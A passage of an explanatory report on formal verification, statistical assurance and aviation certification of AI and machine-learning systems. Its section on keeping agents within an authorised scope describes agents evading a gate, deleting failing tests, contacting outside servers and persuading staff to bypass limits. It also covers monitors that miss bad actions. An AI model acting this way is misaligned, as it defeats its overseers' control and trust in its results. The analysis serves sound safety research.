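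Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies. First, they argue that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down where others can challenge them. That is a good reason to build world models, but not to call the result guaranteed. Second, they argue that an AI system could be dangerous only if it could plan reliably in the real world, so accurate world models must be possible. This reply seems weaker, because a proof has to cover every route an attacker could take, while the attacker has to predict only one that works.

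*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area but says that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Suppose the specification says that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. A painkiller dose that helps one user may injure another who has liver disease, so whether the advice is harmful depends on facts that aren't in the conversation. Developers could use a simpler proxy, such as requiring every medical answer to recommend seeing a doctor. A system optimised for this proxy could pass by adding that recommendation to dangerous advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate to remain reliable when a capable system optimises against it.

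They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for, and that narrower specifications are already feasible. Their examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A rule against listed pathogens requires little knowledge of biology because the machine only has to compare sequences. For the same reason, it doesn't protect against a harmful virus that isn't on the list.

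Some recent papers claim that verification has limits that engineering could not remove. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) encodes an AI system's behaviours as binary strings. It concludes that no finite verifier can certify every acceptable behaviour once behaviours become complex enough, even with unlimited computing time. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for gatekeepers that screen AI agents.

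Such theorems rule out completeness, as Rice's theorem does for ordinary programs, but they don't rule out soundness. A gatekeeper can reject every plan that it can't prove safe, but it will then also reject some safe and useful ones, and the theorems don't establish how many.

### "Stay within the authorised scope"

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or sending messages. One requirement is that it should do only what its user has authorised. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

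Part of this requirement is easy to formalise. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a rounding error in its billing software. A small program, the gate, receives each action the agent requests and carries it out only if it is on a list. The list allows the agent to read and change files in the billing folder and to run the tests. The specification is then:

for every sequence of requests: every action the gate carries out is on the list

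The proof concerns only the gate. It covers every request any model could make, so it holds even if the model is trying to escape. *Containment Verification* (2026) develops proofs of this kind, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification to keep agents within approved systems.

The guarantee fails if the agent can affect anything without going through the gate. For example, running the tests executes code that the agent may have rewritten, and that code might contact an outside server. *Containment Verification* therefore recommends combining the proof with a sandbox, which isolates the running code from other systems. The proof also doesn't cover timing, hardware, or side channels (indirect ways of leaking information).

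Even with a perfect gate, the agent could stay within the list and still exceed the scope. It could eliminate the test failures by deleting the tests, since they are files in the billing folder. The company could forbid changes to tests, but then the agent couldn't correct a faulty one. If the agent is also allowed to write to staff, it could persuade someone to do what the gate would refuse. *Containment Verification* excludes deception and manipulation from its guarantees because they depend on what a message means.

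The company wants the agent to take only actions that the person who set the task would approve of, but the theorem guarantees only that the agent takes no action outside the list. For one routine task, a careful engineer can write a list that closely matches what that person would approve of. A general-purpose model receives millions of different tasks, and each would need its own list. If another model writes the lists from users' requests, there is no proof that it translates those requests correctly.

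### What the ARIA programme has produced

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The original 2024 plan was to build mathematical tools, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results in real applications. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying gatekeeper. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for applications.

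Much of that plan has since changed. ARIA stopped the phase for training specialised AI systems shortly before applications closed. It explained in November 2025 that general AI models were improving so fast that it expected many of the needed abilities to arrive anyway (ARIA 2025). It moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools. ARIA later cancelled the second phase of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. In the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme aims instead to make society more resilient.

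By late 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, also describes a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes, and is now working with industrial partners. The page doesn't mention any finished system that runs with a proved guarantee.

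The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call this a failure. But it now focuses on ordinary software, where precise specifications are most often available. Ammann points to an earlier US military research programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers. The tests were on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. That is good evidence for proofs about the software around an AI model, but we can learn little from it about the model itself.

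### Proofs from inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used it to shorten proofs of lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers.

A model that takes four numbers from 0 to 63 has about 17 million possible inputs. The simplest proof is to run the model on all of them, which gives its exact accuracy, but each additional number makes the proof 64 times as long. A language model that takes 2,048 pieces of text from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁶²³ possible inputs.

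A shorter proof relies on how the model works. Suppose its attention layer gives most weight to the largest number, and the rest of the model copies that number to the output. The proof can then check how much more weight attention gives the larger number in each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers. It loses precision when it combines the worst results for several pairs, because those results may never occur together. It might prove 90% accuracy for a model that is right 99% of the time.

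Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies by their length and by how tight a limit they gave. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter limits. The main obstacle was noise in the weights that no explanation accounts for. Suppose 1,000 small errors of 0.01 each, positive or negative, affect a score. A short proof has to assume that they all have the same sign and add up to 10, although the total is typically about 0.3 if the signs are unrelated.

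For full-sized language models, researchers usually explain a substitute network rather than the model itself. A single neuron in the model often responds to many unrelated things, so they train the substitute to imitate part of the model using "features", most of which are inactive for any given text. Each feature gets a readable label based on the texts that activate it. An auditor might refuse a request because a feature labelled "pathogen" is active.

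In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how stable such readings are. They reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after, dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across the two lists. In the worst layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, one kind of stand-in scored 0.27 (about eight shared features out of 20) after a single word was replaced by a synonym, and 0.05 (about two) after another language model rephrased the whole sentence. On the newer model Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding scores were 0.62 and 0.33. Some of the change may come from the underlying model, since GPT-2's own prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the single-synonym versions.

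Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound the gap between the stand-in and the part of the model it imitates. If h is an input to that part, the property is

for every h in a given set: no output of the stand-in differs from the model's by more than δ

As with paired copies of a network, the verifier works on the difference between the two. The proved gap was substantial in every layer of GPT-2 and was larger in later ones. Set-based training of a stand-in for one layer cut its proved δ by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20.

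Each of these proofs covers only a single layer. Ladner and Althoff built the set of inputs for each layer from the values they observed for reworded sentences, because verifiers can't yet follow the sentences through the whole model. They propose linking the layers by proving that everything one block can output lies within the set verified for the next, but their current sets are too small for this. A small δ also wouldn't show that the labels are right, or that the stand-in has a feature for every dangerous idea the model can represent.

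### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, is looking for a kind of argument that is weaker than proof but still uses the model's internals. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls this a heuristic argument. In such an argument, one treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then revises the estimate. For the 1,000 small errors above, the estimated total would be about 0.3, instead of an assumed 10.

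This could help with failures that are too rare to find by sampling. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions once in 1,000 tasks, and a monitor misses a bad action once in 1,000. If these failures are independent, they coincide once in a million tasks. Then someone notices that one task in 1,000 uses an unusual file format, on which the agent and the monitor each fail half the time. Those tasks alone make the failures coincide about once in 4,000 tasks, so the estimate rises 250-fold.

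Unlike a proved limit, which stays valid whatever anyone discovers later, a heuristic estimate can be far too low until someone notices a connection it missed. Training makes hidden connections likely because it adjusts all the weights together. Heuristic estimation may scale better than proof, but it gives up soundness, so an authority would have to judge whether the search for connections had been thorough enough.

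### When AI writes the proofs

AI systems can now write mathematical proofs that a proof assistant checks. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to formalise the proofs in their own paper in Lean. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a small program checks every step. For decades, formal verification was very laborious and few engineers could do it. *AI Security Priorities* predicts that AI coding agents will make it cheaper and more widely usable.

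This weakens the old objection that formal methods cost too much, but it does much less to ensure that the specification is right. Even if an AI system proves φ3 in a second, the proof doesn't cover the nearly head-on encounters that the formula misses. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them, which people have to understand and check carefully. That checking could even get harder if proofs become easier to produce, because people would have many more specifications to read.

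AI can also help write specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise a proposed specification or to find cases where two candidates give different answers. For φ3, it could show an engineer one of the missed encounters, and the engineer could say at once whether the rule should apply. But if an agent deletes a failing test, whether it has exceeded its authority depends on what the user wanted, and the user may not have thought about it.

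## What evidence is used where no proof can be had, and what do authorities accept?

Most learned systems that people want to use are too large to verify or have no complete specification. Developers must therefore rely on weaker evidence, such as exhaustive checks on a grid, statistical guarantees and ordinary tests, or build safeguards that limit the damage from errors. Aviation authorities are still working out how much of this they will accept.

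### Checking every point on a grid

The closest substitute for a proof is testing every input, which is possible if the system rounds its inputs to a finite number of values. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* does this for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents. For both, a lookup table gives the correct advisory at every point of a grid.

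HCAS uses 40 small networks, each covering all 53,792 combinations of 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings. After training, a program runs each network on every combination and compares its advisory with the table's. Where they differ, the program stores the combination and the table's advisory in a list of exceptions. In flight, the system checks the list first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The network and list together therefore match the table at every grid point regardless of the network's accuracy, though a less accurate network needs a longer list.

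| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks and exceptions | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The lookup table for the real system, ACAS X, would need at least 4 GiB, while a current flight management computer has about 0.5 GiB. But HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than ACAS X. HCAS, for example, assumes both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A comparable grid for the real horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion points per network instead of 53,792.

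The guarantee also covers only the grid points, and the system rounds every real reading to the nearest one. If the 41 bearings are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, so rounding can shift the intruder's bearing by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that is almost 800 feet sideways, more than the 500 feet that define a near mid-air collision. The original table-based systems avoid this by interpolating between neighbouring points. An earlier Safety Net, from 2021, used verifiers to prove agreement over whole boxes instead of single points, but only for one pair of speeds and one moment of the encounter.

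The developers conclude that their method meets several of EASA's objectives. For example, they argue that the generalisation gap is zero because the grid leaves no new data to generalise to. EASA has not ruled on their conclusion. The method also needs a table of correct answers, which the designers of a bearing-wear estimator don't have. If the table contains a dangerous advisory, the system will reproduce it.

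### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, gives a statistical guarantee for one input at a time. Setting the runner-up's probability to 1 − p, the highest it can be, simplifies the earlier formula for the certified radius to

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability of the most common answer. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius r is 1.16.

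The formula comes from a worst case. Suppose 99% of the noisy copies are classified as "worn". The prediction is easiest to change if the other 1% all lie beyond a flat boundary on one side of the input. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.5, 1% of the copies land more than 2.33 standard deviations away in any given direction, so this boundary is 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16 away. If the input moves less than 1.16 towards the boundary, more than half of its noisy copies still fall on the "worn" side.

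This argument treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks of any size. The radius measures straight-line distance across all the inputs together. For a small photograph with 3,072 colour values, a radius of 1.16 allows every value to change by about 0.021, or roughly 5/255.

The radius that developers can claim depends on the number of noisy copies they test. If all of 1,000 copies get the answer "worn", the probability p of that answer is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.23. With 100,000 copies the radius rises only to 1.91, and a radius of 5 would take about 10²⁴ copies. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the images harder to recognise.

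The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network alone, so the deployed system must also classify many copies of every input. At one millisecond each, 1,000 copies take a second, which is too slow for many in-flight functions.

### Conformal bounds

A conformal bound predicts how large an error is likely to be in the next case. The 99% limit that Huang and colleagues gave for their robot arm is one example. Their limit was the k-th smallest deviation from n test runs, where

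k = (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

and α is the accepted chance of exceeding the limit. With n = 200 and α = 0.01, k is 199.

The proof is a counting argument. If the next run comes from the same source as the 200 test runs, its deviation is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. At least 199 of those places are within the limit, so the probability that the run stays within it is at least 199/201, or just over 99%.

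The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Moments within a single run resemble each other, so Huang and colleagues treated each run as one case and kept only its largest deviation. In service, heat or a loose mounting could still break exchangeability by moving the camera in ways the test runs didn't include.

Even if the runs are exchangeable, the 99% is an average over all conditions. If 2% of runs take place at night, the limit could fail in half of them without breaking the guarantee. High confidence also requires many runs, because k can't be larger than n. A guarantee of 99.9% requires at least 999 runs, and lowering the chance of failure to one in a billion requires almost a billion runs.

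### How far testing can go

If a system fails each independent test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 3,000 tests, that upper limit is 0.1%.

Aviation engineers aim to keep the rate of failures that could destroy an aircraft at or below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Showing this by testing would take about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours.

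A computer can run a small network on three billion inputs in under an hour, but the tests also have to be independent and come from the conditions the system will meet in service. A camera recording 30 images a second on 100 two-hour flights produces 21.6 million images, but if low sun or a dirty lens affects a whole flight, there are only 100 independent tests. A perfect result then shows only that such faults affect less than 3% of flights. A simulator can supply as many flights as the developers want, but the limit on the fault rate then applies only to simulated flights.

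Authorities don't require developers to estimate a failure rate for ordinary software. Under DO-178C, developers follow a stricter process for more critical software. But that process depends on tracing code to requirements, which doesn't work for learned weights.

### Monitors and backups

If nobody can show that a network is always right, engineers can limit the effects of its errors. In run-time assurance, a monitor watches the network's outputs or the state of the aircraft, and a switch hands control to a simpler backup if the monitor detects a possible problem. Engineers can verify the monitor, switch and backup by conventional means. The monitor must always react early enough for the backup to recover.

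The monitor must also be able to detect when the network is wrong. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a perception system that uses a neural network to estimate the aircraft's position. The flight management system compares the three estimates and must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

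At ten cycles per second, this would take one second, during which an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second covers 60 metres. The rule would also miss an error if two networks agreed on the same wrong position. That could happen if the networks learned from similar images and fresh snow hid the same markings from two cameras. Paul and colleagues describe the comparison as a simple example and say other solutions exist. Snow wouldn't affect a monitor that uses satellite navigation, but if the monitor's own error can reach 3 metres, it can't reliably detect a 2-metre error in the network's position.

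In many planned systems, the backup is a person. This works only if that person can recognise a wrong answer in time and knows what to do. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's expected role is also realistic in abnormal conditions.

### Putting the evidence together

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. Paul and colleagues build theirs on three "overarching properties", which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't suit:

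- Intent means that the engineers have defined the right behaviour.
- Correctness means that the product behaves as defined under all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that anything else in the product has no unacceptable effect.

For the wear estimator, Intent would include the judgement that 70% is the right minimum at 8 mm/s, and Correctness could include a proof that the estimator meets that minimum. Innocuity could rely on a display that rejects any estimate above 100%, in which case evidence that the display works would also be needed.

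In the runway study, Paul and colleagues assume the highest safety level, A, at which a failure could be catastrophic. They work out how errors in a network could endanger the aircraft, then write requirements to counter them. To make the network robust, for example, they require training data to include every known kind of non-adversarial variation that can affect the output. An auditor can check whether developers followed this rule, but a network trained on such data may still fail. They leave open how to estimate a network's failure probability, how to test whether data are representative, and how to detect failures in operation.

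An assurance case can look stronger than it is if it counts the same evidence twice. Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault. A sound model always passes a certain test, but a faulty one passes 10% of the time. After one pass, the chance of a fault is 2.4%. A second pass on independent data lowers it to 0.25%. But if the second test uses the same data as the first, a faulty model that passed the first will probably pass the second too, and the chance stays near 2.4%.

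Such dependence is easy to overlook when the evidence comes from different methods. If a data set contains no images of snow, the test results, a conformal bound and a monitor's alarm threshold can all fail on a snowy runway. Paul and colleagues require separate data for developing and approving a model, which prevents developers from tuning the model to the approval test. But both sets will still lack snow if the same team collects them in summer.

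### What EASA anticipates

The table compares the evidence that EASA's concept paper anticipates with what proofs can currently add.

| Objective | Evidence EASA anticipates | What proofs can add |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (LM-04, LM-14) | A bound stated in advance and checked on test data | Useful limits for some small models |
| Intended behaviour (LM-10) | Tests that cover all requirements | Proofs of rules that engineers can write as formulas, mostly for models with few inputs |
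| Learning algorithm stability (LM-11) | Control of the effects of changed data, random starting values and settings | Limits on the effect of changed data, for short training runs with everything else fixed |
| Trained model stability (LM-12) | Tests with fluctuating inputs across the whole operational design domain (ODD) | Proofs around single inputs, or over the whole ODD if there are few inputs |
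| Robustness (LM-13) | Tests in rare and adverse conditions, with formal methods as a promising addition that is so far limited to local evaluations | Counterexamples for retraining, and proofs around single inputs |
| Conversion (IMP-06) | Specific verification methods, such as formal ones | A proved limit on the difference between the two versions |
| Stability and robustness of the inference model (IMP-09, IMP-10) | The same checks on the converted model | The same proofs, if they account for rounding on the target computer |

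Tests remain the main evidence for most of these objectives, and none depends on a proof alone. For generalisation, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that EASA's guidance describes the bounds from learning theory as typically too loose for large networks.

EASA has not settled which formal methods it would accept. The report from its ForMuLA project with Collins Aerospace does not recommend specific methods or tools. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer list formal methods and run-time monitors among the techniques still being explored as acceptable means of compliance.

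Outside aviation, the standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It can help a developer and an auditor agree on what a proof should contain, but it doesn't specify how robust a particular aircraft system has to be.

### European rules in late 2026

Until formal rules exist, EASA can refer to the concept paper in the documents that set special terms for individual certification projects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, several manufacturers and suppliers had already applied on this basis, and the first approvals were expected by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities doesn't name any approved system.

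EASA began formal rulemaking in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal that contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and add this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's list of recent work in September 2026 includes only the first proposal.

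EASA (2026) is also revising its guidance, and accepted comments on the proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, it keeps the objective on intended behaviour almost word for word and merges the stability and robustness objectives for the inference model into one. The draft also separates the generalisation bound that developers predict in advance from the one they check afterwards.

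EASA wants the effort to be proportionate to the risk. For AI tools used by approved organisations, its September paper suggests a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An AI system that writes proofs for a trusted proof checker might meet that condition. If engineers rely on the output without that verification, the tool needs qualification.

### A shared standard, still in draft

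The European and American authorities both accept DO-178C for software. The planned equivalent for machine learning is ED-324, also called ARP6983. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing it, with authorities taking part.

EUROCAE opened a draft of ED-324 for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At that time SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

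Aviation grades functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA likewise said it would at first accept only applications that have no learned components at levels A or B and that use supervised learning completed before the system enters service.

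### The American approach

The FAA starts from individual applications. When an applicant proposes something that existing rules don't cover, the FAA and the applicant agree on the necessary evidence in a document called an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that takes much more computation. Collins chose a function whose failure has only minor consequences (level D), and the pilot makes the final decision.

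Bezzecchi and colleagues write that Collins submitted the network's design and operational design domain (ODD), an account of its training and data, and test results showing that it met its requirements. The FAA agreed to a means of compliance based on this kind of evidence. That is a precedent, but for an advisory function with little at stake, so it doesn't show what the FAA would require from a network that steers an aircraft.

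The FAA-sponsored runway study, published in July 2026, examines that harder case. But the system is hypothetical, and the report states that it does not represent FAA policy.

### Where the two approaches differ

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards first" and the American one "applications first", but in practice the two overlap. EASA also handles early applications individually, and the FAA also wants an industry standard. Both are starting with models that don't change in service and with less critical functions. Neither lowers its demands on a learned component just because the component is part of a larger system.

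They differ more in what they want to examine. EASA's objectives follow the whole development process, from collecting the data to running the finished model. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on that process and too little on the deployed model. It has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements:

- the precision of the model, compared with its data
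- its behaviour inside and outside the ODD
- the expected error in use
- the level of confidence in its output
- its sensitivity to changes in the input
- the completeness of the data

Sensitivity is close to what EASA calls trained model stability, and a verifier can bound it. But none of the six covers how much the model would change if its training data were slightly different. A proof of learning algorithm stability would therefore address something that EASA explicitly asks about but the FAA so far does not.

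There are good arguments both for judging the finished model and for judging the process that produced it. The aircraft runs the finished model, and a careful process can still produce a bad one. But tests of the finished model can miss errors in how it was made. For example, if one faulty gauge supplied both the training and test data for a wear estimator, the estimator could pass every test and still be wrong about real bearings.

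EASA's approach lets manufacturers see early what they may have to show, but the guidance keeps changing while the rules are written. The FAA's approach produced an agreed means of compliance for a real product, although the next applicant may have to negotiate its own. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, warn that satisfying the two authorities separately could make learned systems too expensive to develop. They recommend joint pilot projects and more published guidance on common uses.

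For now, the lack of an agreed standard is most serious at levels A and B. Collision-avoidance networks are among the models that verifiers handle best, but a wrong advisory from one can cause a collision. A system that relied on them without another safeguard would probably be too critical for EASA's initial approvals and for the first edition of ED-324.
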